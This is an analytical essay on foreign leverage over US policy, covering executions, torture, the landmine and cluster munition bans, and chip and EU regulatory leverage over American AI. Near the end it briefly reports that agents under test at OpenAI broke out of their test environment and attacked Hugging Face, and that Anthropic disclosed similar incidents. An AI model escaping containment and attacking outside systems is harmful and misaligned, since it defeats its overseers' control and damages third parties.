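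The table gives the number of executions each year. The 2025 figure is from Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), and the half-year figure for 2026 is from the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
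| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026, to June | 16 |

*Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* (Gibson and Lain 2015), written while executions were falling, argued that European governments had achieved through the drug trade what they could not achieve through treaties. The law professor Eric Berger later observed that executions had stopped in numerous states, often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court let states do largely what they wanted. Those problems did obstruct executions, but the annual number had already dropped by more than half from 98 in 1999 by 2010, before any export control existed. The pandemic also held the numbers down in 2020 and 2021.

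The United States executed 47 people in 2025, one more than in the year Britain first acted. Most of the increase from 2024 came from Florida, which went from one execution to 19 while the rest of the country went from 24 to 28, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). Since 2017 Florida had used a combination of drugs it could obtain, so the number of executions there depended on how many death warrants its governor signed. The Trump administration has also encouraged states to carry out more executions.

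The longer decline of the death penalty has mostly domestic causes. American courts imposed only 12 new death sentences in the first half of 2026, and the death row population has fallen by 47 per cent since 2001. NPR's *Executions nearly doubled in the U.S. last year, and soared abroad* (2026) reports that Gallup found 52 per cent of Americans in favour of the death penalty in October 2025, the lowest level since 1972. Gibson and Lain believe that European attitudes influenced American debate as well as the supply of execution drugs. They may be right, but jurors also had American reasons for doubt, particularly wrongful convictions. The controls on the drugs probably saved some prisoners whose lawyers won their appeals during the delay, and left others to die by cruder methods.

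### The juvenile death penalty

In the campaign against executing people for crimes committed before the age of 18, foreign governments could only present arguments to an American court, because they had nothing to withhold from the United States.

International treaties were of little direct use. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute juvenile offenders, and several European governments objected. By 2005 it was one of two countries, with Somalia, that had not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bans the practice. (It has also stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.)

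*Roper v. Simmons* ended the execution of juvenile offenders in the United States. Christopher Simmons had committed a murder in Missouri at 17. The European Union, English barristers and a group of Nobel peace laureates submitted briefs supporting him. Former American diplomats argued that such executions damaged the country's standing abroad, much as the Justice Department had argued about segregation in 1952. On 1 March 2005 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before 18. About 70 prisoners left death row as a result.

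Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the majority, based the ruling on two domestic grounds. Thirty states already banned the juvenile death penalty or had no death penalty at all, and teenagers are less mature and easier to influence than adults. He turned to foreign practice only afterwards, noting that no other country still officially approved of the juvenile death penalty. He wrote that world opinion, "while not controlling our outcome", provided significant confirmation of the Court's conclusion.

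Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the majority cited foreign law when it supported their view and ignored it on subjects such as abortion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that foreign opinion was relevant, but dissented because she saw no genuine consensus among Americans for it to confirm.

The timing suggests she described foreign opinion's role accurately. In 1989 the Court upheld the execution of 16- and 17-year-old offenders, although most of the world already opposed it. Between the two rulings, five more states gave up the practice, and in 2002 the Court used similar reasoning to bar the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Kennedy had voted with the majority in 1989. Foreign opinion may have made him more comfortable with changing his mind, but the change at home came first. Even so, the result was more complete than anything the drug controls achieved,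 because a Supreme Court ruling binds every state.

### Torture after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. Interrogators kept some of them awake for days, locked them in small boxes or waterboarded them, pouring water over a cloth on the face to make them feel they were drowning.

In a 2013 chapter on the United States and torture, Sikkink tests the "spiral model", which she developed with Thomas Risse and Stephen Ropp to describe how repressive governments change. In the model, a government represses, denies the abuses, makes tactical concessions under pressure, accepts the rule in its laws and finally obeys it. The United States had reached the fourth stage before the abuses began, since it had ratified the Convention Against Torture in 1994 and made torture abroad a crime. It then went backwards, as its lawyers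 redefined torture so narrowly that the definition excluded the CIA's methods. According to the model, outside pressure will push such a government forward again, but Sikkink finds that it had little effect on a country powerful enough to live with foreign disapproval.

The main restraints on the programme came from within the United States. Journalists published photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run jail in Iraq, in April 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew its most notorious legal memo that June. Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam, led Congress in banning cruel treatment of detainees in 2005. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to detainees from al-Qaeda. President Obama formally closed the programme in January 2009, but no senior official was charged.

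Allied countries investigated at length how the United States treated detainees. A Canadian inquiry cleared Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom American officials had sent to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. Canada apologised and paid him more than C$10 million, but Washington kept him on its watchlist. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, mapped the CIA's flights and prisons. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a cleric in Milan. Successive Italian justice ministers declined to pursue their extradition, and the German government made the same choice about 13 CIA suspects. Ministers in these countries were unwilling to confront Washington, even though judges and investigators had been willing to. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Poland, Lithuania, Romania and North Macedonia for their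 part in the CIA programme, but it could not rule against the United States, which is outside its jurisdiction.

Allies got some of what they asked for. Britain had brought all nine of its citizens home from Guantánamo Bay by January 2005, a small concession of the kind the Soviet Union and China also made. The countries that hosted the CIA's secret prisons had more power, because the agency could not operate there without their consent. After the *Washington Post* reported in November 2005 that some of the prisons were in Eastern Europe, one host government told the CIA to close its prison. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2014 that the detention programme had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, reduced cooperation from other nations and legal concerns at home. The host governments' withdrawal did more to end it than any ally's protest, though they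 were mainly protecting themselves from scandal.

Belgium went further, and American pressure made it back down. A 1993 law, widened in 1999, allowed Belgian courts to try war crimes committed anywhere by anyone, a power called universal jurisdiction. In 2003 complainants used it to accuse former president George H. W. Bush and other officials over the 1991 Gulf War, and General Tommy Franks over the invasion of Iraq. None of these complaints concerned the CIA's prisons, but the law could have reached those responsible for them. On 12 June Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the United States would oppose further spending on NATO's new headquarters in Brussels while the law stood, and questioned whether American officials could safely go there. Less than two months later, in August, Belgium repealed the law and kept only cases with a clear Belgian connection, so Rumsfeld never had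 to carry out the threat. Clinton's threat to China in 1994 had lasted a year and failed, partly because carrying it out would have cost American companies money, whereas moving NATO meetings would have done Washington little harm.

| Question | Segregation, 1946–1957 | Execution drugs, from 2010 | Juvenile death penalty, to 2005 | Torture, 2002–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | Yes in the South and in Congress, less so in federal courts | Partly: courts deferred to the states | No | Detainees were; their American supporters were not |
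| Did an ally state take up the cause? | No, though Moscow publicised it | Yes, Britain and the EU | Yes, in briefs to the Court | Investigators and judges did; ministers mostly held back |
| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | There was no ally; Washington feared losing influence in Asia and Africa | Yes, control over supply | Moral leverage only | Host countries could close prisons, and some did |
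| Did the target change? | The law did; most Southern schools did not for years | Executions slowed, then returned to their 2010 level | Yes, in every state | Yes, without prosecutions |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Probably, but perhaps later | Executions were already falling | Probably, as more states dropped the practice | Mostly, through Congress, the Court and the 2008 election |

### Does foreign criticism move American opinion?

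None of these four changes needed the approval of American voters. If foreign criticism could also win voters over, politicians would have a reason to listen even to critics who had nothing to withhold. Several survey experiments have tested whether it can by randomly assigning Americans to read different arguments about the same policy.

Appeals to international law seem to shift American opinion a little on some subjects. Adam Chilton (2014) told some respondents that solitary confinement in American prisons violated international treaties, and they became modestly more supportive of reform. Geoffrey Wallace (2013) found that mentioning international legal commitments reduced support for torture. But when Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) ran their own experiment on torture, a bare majority of the control group supported it, and telling others that it broke international law, or that it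 violated the US Constitution, made no statistically significant difference. The two torture studies used different wording, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but together they suggest a small and fragile effect. Opinion on solitary confinement was probably easier to move because most Americans had thought little about it, while years of partisan argument had fixed their views on torture.

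The most direct tests of criticism by foreign governments concern climate policy. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) asked Americans about the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions. Shaming by other countries increased support for complying with the agreement. The effect was larger when the United States had partly kept its promises than when it had done nothing, and American leaders could weaken the effect by defending their record. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, unlike in Terman and Voeten's study of governments. Gruffydd-Jones and Terman's finding that foreign shaming raises nationalist feeling among Americans is compatible with this result because people can resent a critic and still think the policy should change.

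Tingley and Tomz also found that Democrats responded to foreign shaming more than Republicans did. If that holds for human rights, a Republican president would lose few of his own voters by ignoring foreign shaming.

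## Did the landmine and cluster munition bans restrain a United States that never joined?

Foreign governments can also try to influence the United States by agreeing on a rule among themselves and leaving Washington to decide whether to follow it, as they have done with two weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Both weapons can kill civilians long after a war, because mines may stay armed for decades and many bomblets fail to explode on landing.

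The United States never joined either treaty, so neither legally binds it. It still made almost no use of antipersonnel mines for about three decades. By contrast, it ratified a treaty against torture and then broke it. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint on mines came from the bans and how much from the army having little use for the weapons.

### Why campaigners went ahead without the great powers

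Six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch and an American veterans' group, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The issue fit Keck and Sikkink's conditions because the victims were mostly civilians and the causal chain from mine to injury was short.

The obvious places to negotiate a ban were the UN disarmament talks in Geneva, but they work by consensus, so any government could block one. In 1996 they produced only new limits on mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa about a year later and sign a total ban. Washington preferred Geneva, where Russia and China would take part. Kozaryn (1997), in *U.S. Seeks Global Land Mine Ban*, reported for the Pentagon that American officials had proposed a worldwide ban in Geneva in January 1997.

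The United States joined the Canadian-led talks late and asked for exceptions for South Korea and for the antipersonnel mines that U.S. forces packed together with antitank mines. The other governments refused. They bet that a strict treaty that some countries would not join would change more than a weak treaty that everyone signed. An exception for Korea would have encouraged other armies to ask for their own. The drawback was that the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran all stayed out.

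Campaigners used the same method against cluster munitions. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* describes how a group of governments and NGOs broke away from the UN weapons talks in November 2006. Norway led the new negotiations, and 94 countries signed the resulting convention two years later. American diplomats did not attend even as observers, but cables published by WikiLeaks show that they lobbied allies. They wanted soldiers from member states to still be able to fight alongside American forces, and the final text allows this.

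### American conduct on landmines

Most entries up to 2022 come from *United States*, a country profile by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigns' own research project. Figures are for antipersonnel mines unless marked otherwise.

| Year | Use, production, exports and stockpile | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Used 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait | |
| 1992 | Stopped exports, after sending 5.6 million mines to 38 countries since 1969 | Congress passed an export moratorium |
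| 1994 | | President Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of the weapon |
| 1997 | Made its last mines, about 463,000 | Clinton declined to sign the treaty; his administration later aimed to join in 2006 |
| 2002 | Used one mine, in Afghanistan; held 10.4 million | |
| 2004 | | President George W. Bush dropped the aim of joining but began retiring mines that do not self-destruct |
| 2014 | Held just over 3 million | President Obama barred production, and use outside the Korean Peninsula |
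| 2020 | | President Trump let regional commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Held about 3 million | President Biden restored Obama's limits and the aim of joining |
| 2024 | Sent mines to Ukraine | Biden made an exception to his own policy |
| 2025 | | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to lift the geographic limits |
| 2026 | Reportedly dropped antitank mines in Iran; use of antipersonnel mines unconfirmed | |

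Part of the fall in the stockpile came from reclassifying mines rather than destroying them. A Pentagon document from 2010 lists 3.3 million mines and another 7.2 million that the military had suspended or set aside, most of them apparently for destruction. Together these roughly equal the total for 2002. The usable mines contain batteries that will run out by the early 2030s, and Obama's policy ruled out replacing the mines. If no later president bought new ones, the United States would run out of usable mines without ever signing the treaty.

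Current policy allows antipersonnel mines again, but the detailed rules are unclear. *Америка снимет запрет на применение противопехотных мин*, from the Azerbaijani news site haqqin.az, relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth's December 2025 memo gave officials 90 days to write them. In April 2026, after that deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the policy was, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, lists the United States as once again one of the countries that develop, produce or acquire antipersonnel mines. But Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a summary of that year's Landmine Monitor, does not include the United States among the five countries that appear to be actively producing or developing them.

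The letter followed reports of landmines in Iran during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In late March, photographs and video showed American-made Gator mines in Kafari, a village near Shiraz. The investigative group Bellingcat placed some of them about two kilometres from the entrance to a reported missile base, and said the United States was the only country in the war known to own this type. 45eNord.ca's *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens ?* (2026) explains that mines at the entrances would stop mobile launchers from leaving and repair crews from arriving. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to say whether it had used them.

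The mines in the pictures were antitank mines, which the treaty does not cover. But every type of Gator bomb in the Monitor's inventory also holds 15 or 22 antipersonnel mines, so a normal load would have scattered both. An analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* (2026) said that the antipersonnel mines might not have been found yet. The Landmine Monitor published that November lists the United States as "possibly" a user, which seems appropriately cautious. If the United States did use antipersonnel mines, Iran would be the first war since 1991 in which it had laid more than one.

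### American conduct on cluster munitions

The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* profile for these weapons covers events up to July 2023.

| Year | Use, production, exports and stockpile | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | The Pentagon ordered that bomblets made from 2005 must fail less than 1 per cent of the time |
| 2003 | Used thousands in the invasion of Iraq | |
| 2004 | Held 5.5 million, with about 728 million bomblets | |
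| 2007 | Last budgeted for new ones for its own forces | |
| 2008 | | The Pentagon promised to stop using, after 2018, weapons that leave more than 1 per cent of bomblets unexploded |
| 2009 | Used them in one strike, in Yemen | Congress banned exports of weapons above the 1 per cent limit |
| 2010 | Removed its stocks from Norway; Britain said that none remained there | |
| 2016 | The last American manufacturer announced that it was stopping production | Obama suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia |
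| 2017 | | The Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline |
| 2023 | Began sending shells to Ukraine | Biden waived the export limit |
| 2025 | Ordered new shells from an Israeli state manufacturer | |
| 2026 | Disclosed a plan to send more to Ukraine; use in Iran alleged but unconfirmed | The 2017 policy still stood |

In 2017 the Pentagon argued that cluster munitions have clear military uses and may do less collateral damage than large single warheads. But on 17 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, condemned Iran's use of cluster munitions against Israel and called the weapon "inherently indiscriminate". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) welcomed the remark but noted a reported US order for cluster munitions from Israel, worth at least $210 million. Mines Action Canada (2026) says that the annual monitoring report also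 found evidence that the United States intends to resume making the weapons itself. A researcher told The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) that there were allegations, which the monitors could not verify, that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran during the war.

### Bower's argument

In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower treats the mine ban as a hard test for international law, because it restricts how armies fight and the strongest armies rejected it. He argues that the ban changed those armies anyway, because a treaty creates expectations about how a respectable state behaves, and a government that stays out still has to deal with allies, journalists and its own officials who share those expectations.

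Bower and a co-author tested the idea on Trump's 2020 reversal in an article for the law and security website Just Security (2021). They found little change in practice, as American forces had neither laid nor bought antipersonnel mines since the announcement. The new policy reserved mines for major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, whereas armies had treated them as ordinary equipment before the ban. The Pentagon had also finished its review in 2018 but did not announce the result until January 2020, which Bower and the co-author interpret as reluctance to defy world opinion. A change of defence secretary in between could equally explain the delay.

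The United States last used mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, so a treaty signed in 1997 cannot have started this restraint. But it might explain why the restraint lasted through long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq under presidents of both parties.

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, a treaty already banned antipersonnel mines but not cluster munitions. US forces used no antipersonnel mines and thousands of cluster munitions. After governments banned cluster munitions too, the United States used them only in the Yemen strike, and its air force said in 2016 that it had not used them against the Islamic State. This is the pattern we would expect if Bower is right. A sceptic could reply that an invading army trying to move quickly has no reason to lay mines in its own path, and that precise bombs suited the later air campaigns better.

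The US Department of Defense unintentionally provided some evidence for Bower's argument when it said, in a statement on the 2020 policy, that the earlier restrictions had left a "critical capability gap". If so, Obama's limits had made the army give up something it wanted. But officials defending a policy have reason to exaggerate the harm done by the one it replaced, and the army then bought nothing to fill the gap.

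### Other reasons for the restraint

The simplest alternative explanation is that the American military rarely needed these weapons. Mines mainly help a defender slow an attacker, and from 1991 the United States usually attacked. Korea was the exception, which is why even Obama and Biden kept an exemption for it. But several retired officers, including some who had commanded forces there, said that antipersonnel mines had little or no value in Korea either. In The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, similarly asks how mines could protect anyone from drones.

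The United States also found substitutes. It has spent more than $2 billion on weapons that could replace antipersonnel mines, including Spider, a networked munition that a soldier sets off by remote control. To replace the cluster warheads on its rockets, it developed one that scatters 160,000 tungsten fragments and leaves no bomblets. The bans probably encouraged this spending, so the substitutes may not be a separate explanation for American restraint. Spider's early design could also have let the victim set it off, which would have made it a mine under the treaty. The Pentagon later decided against that feature.

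Congress has a stronger claim to credit for American restraint. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont led the push for the 1992 moratorium on landmine exports, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and with Senator Dianne Feinstein he won the limit on cluster munition exports in 2009. According to Common Dreams (2009), he hoped the second law would prompt a Pentagon review and reinforce other countries' efforts, as he believed the first had done. On landmines, some of the influence went from Washington to the rest of the world. In 2010, 68 senators supported joining the treaty, one more than ratification requires, but no president has submitted it to the Senate.

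Allies' laws had a smaller effect. Norway and Britain, which no longer host American cluster munitions, are the closest parallel in this case to the countries that closed the CIA's prisons. The weapons may still be in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, all of which joined the convention. Japanese officials held that they could not compel American forces in Japan to do anything about the weapons. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, it moved them through Germany.

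Some campaigners credit investors with ending American production of cluster munitions, because Norway's state pension fund and other European funds had refused to hold shares in Textron, the last manufacturer. But when Textron stopped in August 2016, it attributed the decision, in a filing to the American financial regulator, to falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get sales approved. Three months earlier, Obama had suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia, a major customer, after reports that its coalition had used cluster munitions in civilian areas of Yemen. Investors may have added to the pressure, but the company gave more weight to political conditions in Washington.

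### Ukraine as the hard test

None of these explanations was seriously tested until an American partner badly needed the weapons. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Biden restored the limits on landmines. His officials called the policy a "sharp contrast" to Russian conduct, much as Truman's officials had worried about how segregation looked beside Soviet propaganda. The restriction improved the country's standing when American forces had no use for mines.

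A year later Ukraine was running short of artillery shells, and Biden said that American stocks were low too. The United States still had many cluster shells, and on 7 July 2023 the White House announced that he had approved sending them to Ukraine, although American law capped the failure rate of exported bomblets at 1 per cent. An official said he used a power that lets the president provide aid he considers vital to American security. The Pentagon put the failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent but kept the test data secret, while older figures range from 6 to 14 per cent. A shell with 88 bomblets would leave about two unexploded on the Pentagon's estimate, and between five and twelve on the older ones.

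Within two days of the announcement, leaders of 19 countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, had expressed concern. None of them is recorded as imposing any penalty, and the United States announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). Congress, from which Leahy had retired that January, did not stop the shipments either. Six days after the announcement, the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against banning them.

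Biden also sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in late 2024, when Russian infantry were gaining ground in the east of the country. This ended an export ban that had held for 32 years and contradicted his own 2022 policy, which barred the United States from helping anyone outside Korea do what the Mine Ban Treaty forbids. Ukraine belonged to the treaty, so it broke its obligations by accepting the mines.

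Need therefore explains the policy change better than norms do, but norms still influenced how the administration acted. It tried for more than a year to do without cluster munitions, asked Ukraine for promises about where it would fire them, and sent mines that were supposed to deactivate themselves. These limits may have spared some civilians, but they did not stop the transfers.

### Members that left

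The bans also weakened among their own members. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so, and at least 47 other countries condemned its withdrawal. Nine months later Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026) reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. All five countries border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before the first of the five left. Lebanon has since joined, and the treaty now has 162.

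Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), and Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. The 15 million would be about five times the stockpile the United States reported in 2022. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028.

Ukraine took a different course because the treaty does not let a state at war leave until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and it has since made and used antipersonnel mines, some of which it drops from drones. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of Ukraine's parliament, argues in Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* that his country cannot stay bound by rules when its enemy has no restrictions. Simone Wisotzki,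 of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, replies in the same article that the European departures set a dangerous precedent for other members that face similar pressure.

Kostenko's argument concerns the main weakness of a ban that great powers have not joined, which is that a member bordering one of them must accept a limit that its most dangerous neighbour rejects. In 2021 Bower and his co-author were reassured that Trump's looser policy had not led other countries to bring mines back. Five states have now moved towards doing so, but there is little evidence that they were copying the United States, and the threat from Russia was reason enough.

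### What the bans achieved

Most treaty members have kept to the rules. Of the 162 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, 157 report that they hold no antipersonnel mines, and members have destroyed more than 55 million. Monitors have not confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a country after it joined the convention banning them. In 1997 the White House estimated that mines caused more than 25,000 casualties a year. The Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 from mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, its highest count since 2020. The 1997 estimate was rough and the 2025 count excludes unreported cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that casualties did fall.

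The bans did less to shrink the largest arsenals. Members of the cluster munition convention have destroyed 179 million bomblets, about a quarter of what the United States alone held in 2004. Among non-parties, a ban can make a weapon harder to sell, store abroad and defend in public, and it can strengthen officials who already want to get rid of it. The bans restrained the United States mostly when its commanders had alternatives. They gave nobody the power to stop a president who decided he needed the weapon. An AI red lines treaty would have the same limit if either leading developer stayed out.

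| Question | Landmines, from 1992 | Cluster munitions, from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | No: they won an export ban in Congress, though no president sent the treaty to the Senate | No: they won export limits in Congress |
| Did an ally state take up the cause? | Yes, led by Canada, though it worked for a treaty and did not target Washington directly | Yes, led by Norway |
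| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | Mostly moral leverage | Moral leverage, and control over some storage sites, which few allies used |
| Did the target change? | Yes, for about three decades; it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 and dropped its limits in 2025 | Partly: it almost stopped using them, then sent them to Ukraine in 2023 and began buying again |
| Would it have changed anyway? | The early steps came before the treaty; without it the restraint would probably have been looser | Production might have ended anyway, as new weapons replaced them |

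## Do any foreign states have leverage over American and Chinese AI development?

The United States and China both rely on other countries to develop AI, whereas the governments that banned landmines had little that the United States needed. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of the chips and memory that American AI companies use. These American companies also want to sell in the European Union.

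Foreign states can gain leverage over an AI company more easily than over its government. A foreign regulator that can fine OpenAI or keep its models off the market may change how the company tests them. To change American policy, the regulator would have to change how the White House or Congress sees its own interests, and the Trump administration has often sided with American companies when foreign governments acted against them.

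### Chip machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, at the last minute and under heavy American pressure. Chinese chipmakers switched to DUV machines and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. They have used these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and yields fewer working chips.

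Washington then asked for more. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* describes how the Netherlands began requiring licences for its more advanced DUV models in 2023. That October the United States restricted two older models under its own rules because they contained some American parts, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models and copied the American wording into its own rules. The trade minister said she had acted for Dutch security, and she may have meant it, but the United States had already restricted the machines.

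The next American demand is the MATCH Act, a bill that senators and representatives of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Washington could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would then have to restrict the foreign equipment itself if diplomacy had failed and delay would harm national security. The bill also covers repairs and software updates for machines already in China. On a visit to Beijing in November, the Dutch foreign minister said his government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The bill's sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

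Servicing is probably the stronger lever. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Critics of the MATCH Act say Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy them. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban would reduce its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. China accounted for 29 to 33 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025 (the two reports differ), and Beijing could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical raw materials.

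The Netherlands has leverage over China through its chipmaking machines, but it has used it mostly at Washington's request and for Washington's purposes. The Carter administration offered Argentina a loan in return for a human rights inspection, but nobody has offered China chipmaking machines in return for safer AI. The export controls are meant to keep Chinese chipmakers behind, so Chinese leaders have no obvious concession they could make to get them lifted.

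The Dutch government could in theory put pressure on the United States by refusing machines or maintenance to the factories that make chips for American companies. It has given no public sign of considering this. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, needs American parts, and those factories are its best customers.

### Chips and memory

Taiwan and South Korea could hurt American AI companies more directly. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and other American companies design. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory those chips use. If either government stopped exports, American labs could keep using the chips they own but would struggle to get more.

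Neither Taiwan nor South Korea is known to have threatened this over AI policy, and both have strong reasons not to. Taiwan buys American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks, while South Korea hosts American troops. Both are also vulnerable to American tariffs. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs on 14 economies. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) lists rates of up to 15 per cent for Taiwan and South Korea, and 25 per cent if talks with them go badly.

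American law also applies inside Taiwanese and Korean factories. Under a chip rule that took effect on 19 November, a manufacturer anywhere in the world needs an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the company that designed them lacks approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this will immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers, so the rule affects friends of the United States as well as China. Washington can use Taiwanese and Korean production against Chinese companies, but neither Taiwan nor Korea has tried to use that production to influence Washington.

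### Access to the European market

The EU has legal powers over any company that wants to sell AI there, although it supplies nothing as hard to replace as advanced chips. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

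The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. It also asked more than 30 companies for overdue summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the models itself. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies received requests too. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the rules for the riskiest models, although it would be hard to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

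In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another American lab, disclosed similar incidents. On 6 November, the European Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The companies must report such incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

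Virkkunen called these requests a first step that could lead to an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, had already used the word "investigation" in October, relaying a Euronews report. He also noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, whereas some of the agents came from unreleased models in internal tests.

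The Commission has moved faster on subjects that matter less to the companies. On 2 December an EU ban took effect on AI tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the same day the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about such apps on their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). Ordering a leading model off the market would be much harder, because European businesses would lose a product they use and Washington would probably treat the order as an attack on American industry.

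The Act has given the EU no comparable hold over the American government. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU failed to win Trump over to a global AI pact. It renewed its efforts only after American voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres.

### Data centres and investment

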